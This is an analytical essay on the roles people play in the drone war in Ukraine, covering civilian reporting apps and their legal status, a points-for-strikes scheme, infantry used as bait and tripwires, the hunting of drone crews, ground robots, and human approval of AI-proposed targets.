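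Combining sources can make up for a weak report, but only if the sources are independent. Suppose an observer reports enemy fighters 90 percent of the time when they are there and 20 percent of the time when they are not, and there is a 50 percent chance they are there before anyone reports. One report of fighters raises that chance to about 82 percent. Three such reports from observers whose errors are independent raise it to about 99 percent. But if the second and third observers heard the first report and then saw what they expected to see, the true chance may be barely above 82 percent, even though the map shows three matching reports.

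### Soldiers who watch and report

Most of the fighting in Ukraine is no longer between soldiers on the ground, according to the military analyst Michael Kofman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026). Drone units do much of it, and each side tries to push the other's drone units back. The article puts the contested strip at 18 to 24 miles wide. Russian forces send small groups of infantry to infiltrate it. A Ukrainian soldier in a forward position can often do more by reporting such a group than by shooting at it, because a drone crew farther back can strike it.

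Soldiers on the ground can hear voices and engines behind cover, and after a few days they know what is normal there. But they get tired and frightened, and they see much less than a drone overhead. Their presence may draw fire that reveals the enemy, even if they report nothing.

Ukraine now treats finding targets as a task in itself and awards units points for reconnaissance. The defense ministry has made Russian drone crews a priority. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*, a unit can earn points for locating a crew at any distance from the front.

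### Troops with headsets and trackers

Some soldiers supply data without deciding to report anything. US troops use the Team Awareness Kit, a phone app that plots teammates' positions on a shared map. Since 2018 the Army has also been developing the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that adds night vision, maps and teammates' positions to what the wearer sees.

A tracker sends its wearer's position automatically, so no observer's doubt can get lost. The position shown can still be wrong, because it may be several minutes old or a mountain may block the signal. The map shows only people who carry a tracker. Allied troops may not have one and civilians don't, so a blank spot on the map is poor evidence that nobody is there.

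### Ukraine's reporting apps

Ukraine has used two tools to turn large numbers of civilians into sensors. The first, ePPO, is a phone app for reporting threats in the air. A registered user chooses airplane, helicopter, drone, rocket or explosion from a menu, points the phone at the object and presses one button, and the phone adds its location and compass direction (Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, who teach the law of war at US military colleges, in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?*, 2022). According to Perepechko, in *The “ePPO” application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%*, the report appears on air defense officers' maps within two to seven seconds, and AI predicts the object's path.

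The app's menu has no entry for "not sure," so someone who hears an engine in the dark has to choose a category or stay silent. Having many reports partly makes up for this. One phone gives a direction but no distance, so reports from several places help to locate the object as well as confirm it. In October 2022, several people in southern Ukraine spotted a Kalibr cruise missile flying too low for radar to detect. Air defenders shot it down with a shoulder-fired missile after receiving their reports, one of the app's developers said in Ukrinform's *Ingenious mobile app helps down first Russian missile in Ukraine*.

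People had downloaded ePPO more than 180,000 times by November 2022. A deputy defense minister has said that its users help close Ukraine's airspace "by 80%," but it is unclear what that percentage measures.

The second tool, eVorog ("e-Enemy"), is a chatbot for reporting Russian troops and equipment. According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army*, most reports come from Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia, Kherson and Crimea, and the most common subjects are soldiers, strongpoints, tanks, drones and armored vehicles. Users identify themselves through Diia, the government's app for public services. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former digital minister and current defense minister, told TVP World in *Ukraine’s eEnemy chatbot vital for gathering intel on Russian troops* that the service had received more than 660,000 messages in three years. Ukrinform's *Public intelligence*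 gives a similar figure, 674,000, as a number of people rather than messages, so the number of separate observers is uncertain.

The three-year total averages about 4,200 messages a week, but by 2025 Fedorov was describing hundreds a week. Fedorov explains in Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025) that the identity check reduces fake reports from Russian sources. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, since a verified citizen can still confuse one armored vehicle with another.

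### When a civilian who reports loses protection

The law of war protects civilians from attack except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes three tests for direct participation, and an act must meet all of them:

- it is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects;
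- it causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does;
- its purpose is to help one side at the other's expense.

An enemy may lawfully attack civilians who meet the tests and does not have to count harm to them when judging whether a nearby strike is proportionate.

Schmitt and Biggerstaff conclude that people using ePPO meet the criteria for direct participation in hostilities. The app exists to defeat Russian attacks, and air defenders may fire seconds after a report. A report need only be likely to affect Russian operations, so it counts even if the air defenders already know about the missile. In their view, users generally lose their protection from attack once they are actively looking for threats to report, not when they merely download the app.

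In a joint report, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy (2025) set a stricter test, under which passing on information counts as direct participation only in exceptional cases. One example is a civilian supplying exact coordinates as part of a particular strike. It may also count when the civilian's information is the main basis for an attack and closely linked to it in time. A soldier who sees someone filming troops must presume that the person is a protected civilian, who may be warning family members or recording evidence of a crime.

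The Kalibr case might count as direct participation in hostilities under both views, because radar had missed the missile and the air defenders fired soon after the reports. The two views differ over a user who repeats what radar has already shown. An eVorog message about parked trucks, which an analyst files for later, is harder still to treat as part of a particular attack. A report that once went unused for a day may now lead to a strike within minutes. Because the time between report and attack matters to the ICRC's argument, faster systems could weaken the legal protection of the civilians who send the reports.

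The two sides also disagree about people who report repeatedly. According to Fedorov, one eVorog user sent 347 reports. The ICRC holds that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities regain their protection between acts. Schmitt and Biggerstaff call this unworkable and argue that someone with a pattern of reporting remains a lawful target until they clearly stop. Under their rule, soldiers don't have to guess whether a regular spotter is off duty, but civilians can be attacked even when they aren't reporting, based on what the enemy believes they have done with their phones.

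Whether civilians who gather or pass on military information lose their protection from attack can depend on their purpose and knowledge. In the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022), Schmitt argues that users of Sentry, an app that warned Syrian civilians of air strikes, kept their protection even though armed groups could also use the warnings. Schmitt argues that people who collect data for an app also keep their protection if they have no reason to know that a military will use it.

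Soldiers at a checkpoint cannot see which app is open on a civilian's phone. In 2022 the Russian soldier Vadim Shishimarin shot Oleksandr Shelipov, a civilian who was talking on the phone. According to the Kyiv Independent's *First Russian soldier standing trial for war crime in Ukraine*, Shishimarin testified that another soldier had said Shelipov was reporting them. A Ukrainian court convicted Shishimarin of a war crime. A soldier quoted in HCSS's *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023) claimed that troops had permission to shoot anyone with a phone.

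According to DeGroote's *Learning Lessons From Ukraine* (2025), most scholars think governments may encourage civilians to report, although a minority argues that this breaches the duty to protect them. DeGroote criticizes eVorog for not warning users of the danger. Ukraine also put eVorog inside Diia, so a Russian attack on a military tool could disable tax payments and passport renewals. The Geneva Academy wants such apps to show warnings at download, at installation and during use, and wants governments to restrict children's access.

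### Points for filmed strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme awards military units points for video evidence of their strikes, which they can exchange for drones and other equipment. Units upload the videos to DELTA, and specialists verify them before awarding points. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to the office of the President of Ukraine. The defense ministry claimed more than 2 million hits by mid-November 2026 and a rise in the monthly count from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October.

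The full list of point values is secret, but officials have disclosed some of them. The table uses figures from the Philadelphia Inquirer, the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, Christopher Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, and a December 2026 report by the Ukrainian outlet Focus.

| Verified result | Points |
|---|---|
| Infantryman killed or seriously wounded | 12 |
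| Drone pilot killed or seriously wounded | Twice as many as for an infantryman |
| Soldier captured | Ten times as many as for a kill |
| Tank immobilized | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 (2025 value) |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times as many as for a propeller-driven one |

The National Guard has earned 1.7 million points for combat results, worth about $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That comes to about $115 a point, or roughly $1,400 in equipment for killing an infantryman and $14,000 for capturing one.

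The scheme was designed to change what units attack. In 2025 officials raised the value of an infantryman from 2 points to 6 and then to 12, while a destroyed tank stayed at 40. Officials say they made the change because Russia had pulled vehicles back and was sending small groups forward on foot. Drones killed more than 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. The new point values may have contributed to the rise, but so may Russia's new tactics and any increase in the number of drones.

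The reward for captures gives crews a reason to spare a soldier who might surrender. Other rewards are more questionable. A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and sometimes struck disabled vehicles again to earn more points. Crews also have a reason to film everything, since an unrecorded success earns nothing. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* extends the scheme to snipers and air defense crews and adds a bonus for innovative use of uncrewed systems. None of the disclosed point values rewards recognizing a civilian and holding fire.

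### People who confirm hits and label footage

Analysts in a Kyiv office block decide whether each video shows a target that was hit or destroyed. The October 2026 total averages about 8,300 hits a day. Volodia, one of the analysts, told the BBC that hidden artillery was the hardest to assess. A unit loses points when the analysts reject its claim, but by then the strike has already happened. The analysts check what the drone hit and do not review whether the crew should have attacked it.

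Footage also trains target-recognition software. Avengers Labs, a platform from the team behind DELTA, holds about five million images, most of them from DELTA, annotated to identify tanks, artillery, infantry, air defenses and Russian drones. The existing Avengers system analyzes more than 100,000 video streams a month, and how people labeled old footage affects what it flags in new footage.

An annotator who is 60 percent sure that a blurred shape is a tank may have to give it the same label as an obvious tank. Developers can preserve some of the doubt by having several people label each image and recording where they disagree. Even one wrong label in a hundred would mean 50,000 errors in the archive. Videos that crews upload to claim points show attacks they carried out, so they are a poor record of the attacks that crews called off because something looked wrong.

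### Are people better at reading context?

Militaries often justify keeping people involved by saying that people understand context. "Only a human being can bring context to a decision," Ryan McCarthy said when he was US secretary of the Army, in remarks reported by AUSA, an association that supports the Army. Ramos (2026) defends a similar view in *We Shot the Wrong People* by recounting a disaster in which people misread the situation.

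In August 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers watching through high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. After a panicked radio call, Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

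Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but opposes letting a machine make the decision. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that people judge which it is from behavior and social cues, whereas software only computes, comparing pixels with patterns it has learned.

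The account shows that skilled people with several sources can agree and still be wrong. It gives less support to the claim that people read context better, because here they misread it. It also casts some doubt on the proposed remedy. Ramos recalls that every input supported the same conclusion, so software given only those inputs would have found no contradiction and might have made him more confident. It would have needed other data, such as reliable tracker positions for the other Rangers.

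One case cannot show how often people make this mistake or whether a machine would make it less often. Army Times' *Inside a fatal Ranger raid that killed an ISIS-K emir in Afghanistan* (2020) describes a similar mistake on another night, when US troops mortally wounded two Americans even though Rangers had signaled with lasers not to shoot. But people investigate and write about such cases because they went wrong, and the times when a sniper looked again and held fire seldom leave a record. A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, with known answers, and include many in which the right choice was to do nothing. Ramos's experience is not good evidence that people are better at interpreting a stranger's behavior on a street, though that is plausible.

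### What a sensor decides

A person acting as a sensor judges what is there, and someone else usually decides whether to attack it. Front-line observers may have the best information about a target, but they often don't know what weapon the commander will choose or who else is nearby. They can prevent a strike by not reporting a target, but only if no drone or other observer has seen it. A phone user has even less say over what happens after pressing the button, and a soldier wearing a tracker makes no decision.

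Even so, an observer's judgment about facts can determine whether force is used when the commander has no way to check it. Ramos gave the order to fire, but trusted the snipers and gunners to identify the enemy. Their formal role was only to inform their commander's judgment, but the less time and independent information a commander has, the more the decision to use force depends on whether the observer is right.

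## Soldiers as bait, tripwires and targets

Accounts of the war in Ukraine often run together three situations in which people's exposure to fire is part of how the fighting works:

- Bait: commanders send troops forward so that the defenders fire on them and expose their own positions.
- Tripwires: a few widely spaced soldiers occupy a line that drones mostly defend. An enemy who wants the ground has to get past these soldiers or kill them.
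- Targets: drone crews and other operators attract attacks because their machines depend on them.

Commanders use soldiers as bait to draw enemy fire and as tripwires to deter an attack. Drone crews are targets that commanders want to keep hidden.

### Drawing fire

Watling and Reynolds, analysts at the London think tank RUSI, visited Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025. Their report, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), describes how Russian units sent poorly trained soldiers, perhaps eight at a time, toward suspected Ukrainian positions. If a group met resistance, Russian commanders learned where the defenders were and where their units' sectors met. More groups followed, and artillery, drones and glide bombs struck the positions these attacks had exposed. One Ukrainian brigade reported an average of 27 such attacks a day along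 part of its sector. Russian units tended to slow down as their losses grew, and left the line after 30 percent of their soldiers were casualties.

The groups have since become smaller. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that they usually had two to five soldiers by August 2025, while the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* gives one to three. A command post follows each group by drone and steers it by radio. The soldiers try to slip between Ukrainian positions and wait there for others, so drawing fire is no longer their main purpose, though their commanders still learn something if they fail. The infantry now also serves as bait for Ukrainian drone crews. Watling adds that these crews have to search the ground in front of their own lines for infiltrators, which gives Russian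 forces a chance to find and attack the crews.

Between 60 and 70 percent of infiltrators die before they reach the line of contact, according to an officer named Alex in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer*. At that rate, Russia would have to send 15 to 20 soldiers to assemble six near a Ukrainian position. Alex's estimate may be too high, since Ukrainians are more likely to know about the infiltrators they killed than about those who got through unseen.

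Russia used convicts in a similar way before the current tactics developed. The Wagner company recruited them from prisons and sent them forward in waves at Bakhmut in the winter of 2022–23. In February 2023 the White House estimated that convicts made up about 90 percent of Wagner's dead since December. The Russian defense ministry later recruited prisoners for its own assault units.

Small infantry groups worked better for Russia in 2025 than in 2026. Russia gained 30 percent more ground in 2025 after it mostly stopped using armored vehicles, though its infantry casualties mounted, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked the tanks in 2025* (2026). Between February and July 2026 it took about 260 square kilometers, barely a fifth of what it took in the same months of 2025, according to a tally by the Finnish analysis team Black Bird Group in Euromaidan Press (2026).

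### Holding a line with very few people

In Cold War strategy, a tripwire was a force too small to stop an invasion, such as the Western garrison in Berlin, but an attack on it would bring in a much larger force. Some Ukrainian infantry serve a similar purpose on the scale of a treeline. Watling and Reynolds found soldiers in groups of two or three, with about 50 meters between fighting positions. One brigade held 27 kilometers of front with four battalions, or nearly 7 kilometers each. Drones and artillery do much of the killing, in a belt about 30 kilometers deep.

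The defense still needs these soldiers. Drones fly badly in poor weather, when Russian groups prefer to advance, and an infiltrator who reaches an empty position can stay there. But the infantry occupy the most dangerous strip of the battlefield. Watling, citing Ukrainian statistics, reports that most kills by first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, happen within 3 kilometers on either side of the forward Ukrainian positions.

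In some sectors, getting to a position can be more dangerous than holding it, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. Vehicles cannot get close, and some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometers to reach or leave their posts, according to Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. A commander who relieves tired soldiers therefore exposes both the arriving and departing groups to attack. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine 2026* reports that some deployments on both sides have lasted as long as six months, and estimates that casualties on each side rose by about 30 percent in 2025.

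Troops can lose a position without being stormed if their supplies are cut off. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka blamed some Russian advances on attacks against Ukrainian supply routes, which left the brigades unable to sustain their infantry or drone crews.

### The hunt for drone crews

Rubicon, a Russian drone organization that the defense minister set up in August 2024, carried out those attacks. Its combat units typically attack drone teams and supplies well behind the front, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and the planned size of a standard detachment rose from 149 to 474. A Ukrainian battalion commander told CNN, in a story carried by ABC17 News, that his unit had lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week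 of Rubicon's arrival in the Kostiantynivka area.

Russia has tried to kill Ukrainian drone operators since the start of the war, and its Rubicon unit specialized in it. Ukraine also hunts Russian crews, and its points scheme rewards units for doing so. A Ukrainian operator explained in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) that pilots are targeted because they are harder to replace than drones.

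Crews have trouble escaping because an FPV pilot has to stay in one place while flying and a reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes. Hunting crews helps the attacker even when the crews survive. Watling found that the threat had forced pilots farther from the front, which reduces how far their drones can reach into Russian-held ground.

Neither army publishes its losses among drone crews, so it is hard to tell how many have died, and outsiders cannot work out what share of the dead they make up. Rubicon publishes claims about its strikes, and said it had killed Ukrainian troops at a higher rate in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces* (2026). As it grew, Rubicon lowered its standards to recruit faster and took drone teams from regular units, which probably left those units weaker.

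### Is autonomy the cause?

Very little of this depends on machines that choose their own targets. Bidochko reports that the chief executive of Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, estimated that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. One of the more common automatic functions is "pixel lock," a form of terminal guidance that keeps a drone on a target the pilot has picked. A Ukrainian drone commander told Watling in 2025 that his pilots would never use it while they still had a video feed, except against certain kinds of target, because it made them much less effective. Without any autonomous functions, Russian infantry would still cross the fields in twos and threes, and Ukrainian infantry would still be stuck in their holes.

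Cheap drones with human pilots explain much more. Drones made over 80 percent of strikes on enemy targets, according to President Zelensky, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russian forces intensify infiltration attempts on Pokrovsk front*. The figure covers strikes, not casualties, but it helps explain why vehicles have largely disappeared. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometers of the front between August 1 and 24, 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Without vehicles, attackers go on foot in small groups and defenders cannot easily replace the people in forward positions.

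Repeatedly sending poorly trained soldiers along a route where most of them die reflects a policy on manpower rather than the effect of drones. Russia signed up more than 400,000 additional troops in 2024, so it could replace its losses, and Watling describes a "casual disregard" for soldiers' lives that keeps units from accumulating experience. Some Ukrainian assault units face the same kinds of weapons and lose far fewer people. Their officers put losses at 5 to 10 percent in successful attacks prepared over several days, compared with up to 50 percent in unsuccessful assaults without that preparation. These figures come from only two commanders and exaggerate the benefit of preparation by comparing successes with failures, but they still suggest that heavy losses are partly a choice.

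Ukraine's lines are also thin because it is short of infantry. Watling and Reynolds estimate that in early 2025 Russian combat units outnumbered Ukrainian ones by between two and six to one in any given sector. Ukraine used drones to make up for the shortage, but it left gaps for infiltrators to use. Armies used infantry to draw fire long before these machines existed. In the Second World War, the Soviet army called a probing attack of this kind "reconnaissance by battle" and often used penal companies for it.

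Autonomy matters most for drone crews, and it could either lower or raise the risk to them. A drone that no longer needs a radio link would let its crew sit farther back or leave after launch. But if one operator ran many drones, killing that operator would disable more of them.

### Sending robots first

US Army leaders have said for several years that robots should make first contact with an enemy instead of soldiers. The machine would then draw the fire, the opposite of using infantry as bait. But General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, thought replacing soldiers completely was misguided, according to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of his views. He wanted a mix of people and machines that would be lethal and help more American troops survive. The Army has since set up an office called Mission Autonomy to assemble existing robots into usable packages for combat engineering,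 artillery and supply. Bidochko notes that two earlier programs, Future Combat Systems and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled over cost or survivability.

Ukraine has gone further in practice, mostly with supply runs. Its uncrewed ground vehicles completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defense ministry figures reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Units earn points for each mission they log, so part of the rise may come from better record-keeping. But a fourfold increase is too large for that to be the main reason.

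The October total does not show what share of all supply runs robots make. Some units have given their own figures:

| Unit | Work done by ground robots | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment | Up to 90 percent of deliveries | Bidochko |
| 3rd Assault Brigade | All battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead | The brigade, in Bidochko |
| Third Army Corps | About 80 percent of frontline supply work | A battalion commander |

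The last figure comes from an interview reported in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). These units are among the most committed to robots, so the average across the army is probably lower.

Robots often fail to complete their missions, and militaries send them partly because those failures could otherwise kill soldiers. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to rescue him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a journey of 64 kilometers. Losing six stretcher teams to rescue one man would have been unthinkable. A 2024 model by the Ukrainian General Staff projected that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent.

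Attacks by robots alone get more attention but are much rarer. Combat makes up only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. Ukraine carried out its first documented all-robot assault in December 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall robot shield*. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered after an attack by drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian casualties. By April 2026 robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls this a milestone but warns against overinterpreting it.

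Robots have also taken over some defensive work. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill a squad of five Russian infiltrators north of Dobropillia. The squad had expected any counterattack to begin with gunfire from nearby troops, but no troops were nearby. In all these cases, "robot-only" means that no soldiers went forward with the machines, which people still steered.

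In the fall of 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, without soldiers, against Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next attack might succeed. More robots would help if the attack failed for lack of numbers, but they would help less if the Russians could find and hit slow vehicles on open ground as fast as Ukraine sent them.

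### What holding ground and taking prisoners still require

A robot with a machine gun can keep people away from a position. One Ukrainian robot did so for 45 days, two days at a time, according to Amir's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026). But holding ground usually also requires people to search the cellars, dig new shelters, repair what breaks and notice a soldier hiding under the floor. Ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In the attacks Watling describes, robots provide supporting fire and carry supplies, infantry clear the positions with grenades, and fresh infantry then dig in nearby.

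Ukrainian officers and some outside analysts differ somewhat on how far replacement should go. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now perform only 10 percent of the tasks they did before drones became widespread. His corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, which would leave about two thirds in place. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, by contrast, says that Ukraine's emerging concept does not aim to replace soldiers.

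The corps also used robots in Operation Vivaldi, in which a bomber drone dropped an explosive-carrying ground robot behind Russian positions. The corps claims to have regained 277 square kilometers. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that this was a local success that did not decisively change the war. Even if the figure is accurate, aerial drones and infantry helped the robots, so it is hard to say how much of that ground the robots won.

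Surrender also depends on human judgment. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, so an operator has to recognize the gesture through a camera and stop. More than 100 Russian soldiers laid down their arms over one winter thanks to uncrewed systems, according to Fedorov in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. That count includes surrenders to aerial drones. NC13, a Third Army Corps unit that specializes in ground robots, reported taking at least two prisoners who surrendered to its vehicles.

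An operator in a distant command center may be better placed than an infantryman to accept a surrender. The operator is in no immediate danger and can wait to see whether a man with one raised arm is wounded or reaching for a grenade. But the operator has only video to judge by, and the link may drop at a critical moment. After the surrender, people still have to search the prisoner, treat any wounds and hold him somewhere safe. A robot can lead him there, but the route crosses ground where drones attack anyone who moves.

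### The 2020 prediction

In August 2020, a week after an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight, Defense One's *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans* predicted that fighting would increasingly focus on the people who operate, maintain and build robots. It argued that armies can quickly buy more cheap robots, while operators take a long time to recruit and train, and that some machines are useless without them.

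The hunt for drone crews supports this well, as does the reasoning of the operator quoted by Semafor. Russia built an organization of thousands, and hunting drone operators is one of its central tasks.

Even so, Russia seems to use most of its drones against other targets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) reports that Russia's 6th Combined Arms Army assigned about 170 drone crews to zones in the summer of 2025. At least 100 worked within 5 kilometers of the front, against soldiers, equipment and weapons. Up to 60 covered a deeper zone, where their priorities included antennas, artillery and supply routes. Launch sites were a listed priority only in the farthest zone, which had eight crews. Crews closer to the front could still attack any pilots they found, and Rubicon's teams operated in addition to these crews. But the army planned to put far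 more effort into attacking infantry, and the equipment that connects pilots to their drones, than into attacking the pilots.

*In a Robot War* also assumed that losing robots would cost only money. That holds when nobody has to do the robot's job afterward. Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses were forcing Russia to use soldiers and armored vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). If that is right, destroying robots is a way to bring people back within range. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the General Staff's separate tally is lower, at 3,213 since 2022.

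The predicted attacks on factories are harder to attribute to robots. Ukraine strikes Russian arms plants, but it also strikes oil refineries and ammunition depots, and armies bombed one another's factories throughout the Second World War.

### What these soldiers can decide

A Russian infiltrator has almost no say in the use of force. Staff at the command post see more than he does and tell him where to go. He has little training, and if he refuses, his commander can send someone else. Watling and Reynolds report that officers routinely threaten soldiers with execution for retreating, though in practice they often punish retreat by sending them on further attacks in bad conditions. Many soldiers therefore lie low where they are, which is often safer than going back. Surrender is the one refusal that a commander cannot easily reverse, but it requires crossing open ground toward the enemy.

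The right to refuse an unlawful order does little for a soldier used as bait. It protects the people he might wrongly attack, and an order to walk across a field where most of the previous group died is usually lawful, however wasteful.

Ukrainian infantry in an isolated position have more to decide. They choose whether to open fire, which may reveal where they are, and at close range they may be the only ones who can tell an infiltrator from a lost civilian. They have much less choice about being there, because they cannot lawfully leave without orders and leaving may be more dangerous than staying.

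Drone crews exercise the most judgment of the three. They see the target on a screen, and Watling observed that they can see far more targets than they can hit, so someone has to choose. A pilot who decides that a figure in a doorway is not a soldier can fly on, although another crew may decide otherwise. Being hunted makes that judgment worse, because a crew that expects an attack on its shelter has reason to hurry, and one that has moved back to survive can no longer reach some of the places it used to watch.

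## People who approve targets

An officer at a headquarters often has to accept or reject a target that other people or software have already chosen, whereas a drone pilot chooses one from what the camera shows. When officials promise to keep a human in the loop, they usually mean someone in the officer's position.

Normally, an analyst checks the intelligence on a target, a legal adviser gives an opinion and a commander decides whether to approve it. Each of them can examine the target or simply let it through, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened because both can end in an approved strike.

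### How a proposed target becomes a strike

Militaries prepare some targets days or years in advance and find others during the fighting. US doctrine describes two checks for prepared targets. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate. Validation tests whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. When a target appears suddenly, staff must answer the same questions in minutes. Software can propose both kinds of target, and under the unpublished US doctrine of April 2026 it could start some of the steps itself.

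The Cove describes a scenario in which an Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 in the morning. The target is one of seven on a list. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours recording the "pattern of life" there, meaning who comes and goes and when. The model's confidence is 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorize the strike, including thirty seconds for the legal officer.

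The confidence score is easy to misread. If the model is well calibrated, about 6 in every 100 recommendations with a score of 0.94 are wrong. If all seven targets on the list had that score and the errors were independent, there would be a 35 percent chance that at least one was wrong. The score also covers only what the developers trained the model to estimate, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, and not how many people live next door. A model that is given old images can assign a high score to a building that stopped being a barracks ten years ago.

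Titles and procedures vary among armed forces, but the checks are roughly these:

| Person | What they check | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether the target is what the software labeled it, how old the intelligence is, and whether a separate source agrees | Can withhold the target or send it back, though another analyst may submit it again |
| Legal adviser | Whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the rules of engagement allow the strike | Can advise against the strike and raise the objection with a more senior lawyer, but usually cannot veto it |
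| Commander | Whether the evidence and the advice justify the strike | Can reject it, delay it or ask for more information |

Only the commander's refusal reliably stops the strike, and even then the target may return on the next day's list. Analysts and lawyers influence the result mostly through what they tell the commander. When the commander has ninety seconds to decide, their doubts are unlikely to have any effect unless they state them in a sentence or two.

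The Cove proposes that, in addition to who authorized a strike and when, units record the model, its confidence score, the evidence people used to verify the target, and any known problem with the training data. An investigator needs these details because developers may have updated the software and the intelligence files since the strike. Investigators also need a copy of what was on the screen at the time to tell whether the approver missed a warning or never received one.

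### The legal adviser

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on applying the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the protocol but assigns lawyers to its headquarters. The protocol does not require a lawyer to review every strike, and it leaves the decision with the commander. A commander who goes ahead against legal advice does not automatically break the law, since the lawyer may be wrong, but will find it harder to claim later that the problem went unnoticed.

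A lawyer can advise on a single strike or approve a rule that covers many. Approving a rule saves a great deal of time. It works well when the cases are alike, as when a crew may fire on any missile heading toward their ship, but badly when the legality of a strike depends on facts that differ from house to house.

Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether British forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against the forces that depend on it for information. A list that ranks targets by military value omits these risks unless someone adds them.

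The Cove suggests five questions for a legal officer to ask when AI has proposed the target:

- Can we tell that this is a lawful target from evidence other than the AI's?
- Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate?
- Where did the data come from, and is there a known problem with it?
- Do our own rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever our ally's rules are?
- What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

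In The Cove's own scenario, the legal officer would have six seconds for each question. That is enough time to read the question aloud but not to investigate the answer, so the script helps only if the staff have done that work beforehand. The last question seems the most useful, because a good answer to it is often a reason to wait.

### A signature and a review

A signature shows that someone with authority accepted the decision, but the approver can sign without reviewing it, that is, without an examination that could have led to a different decision. An analyst may also review the decision carefully without signing anything.

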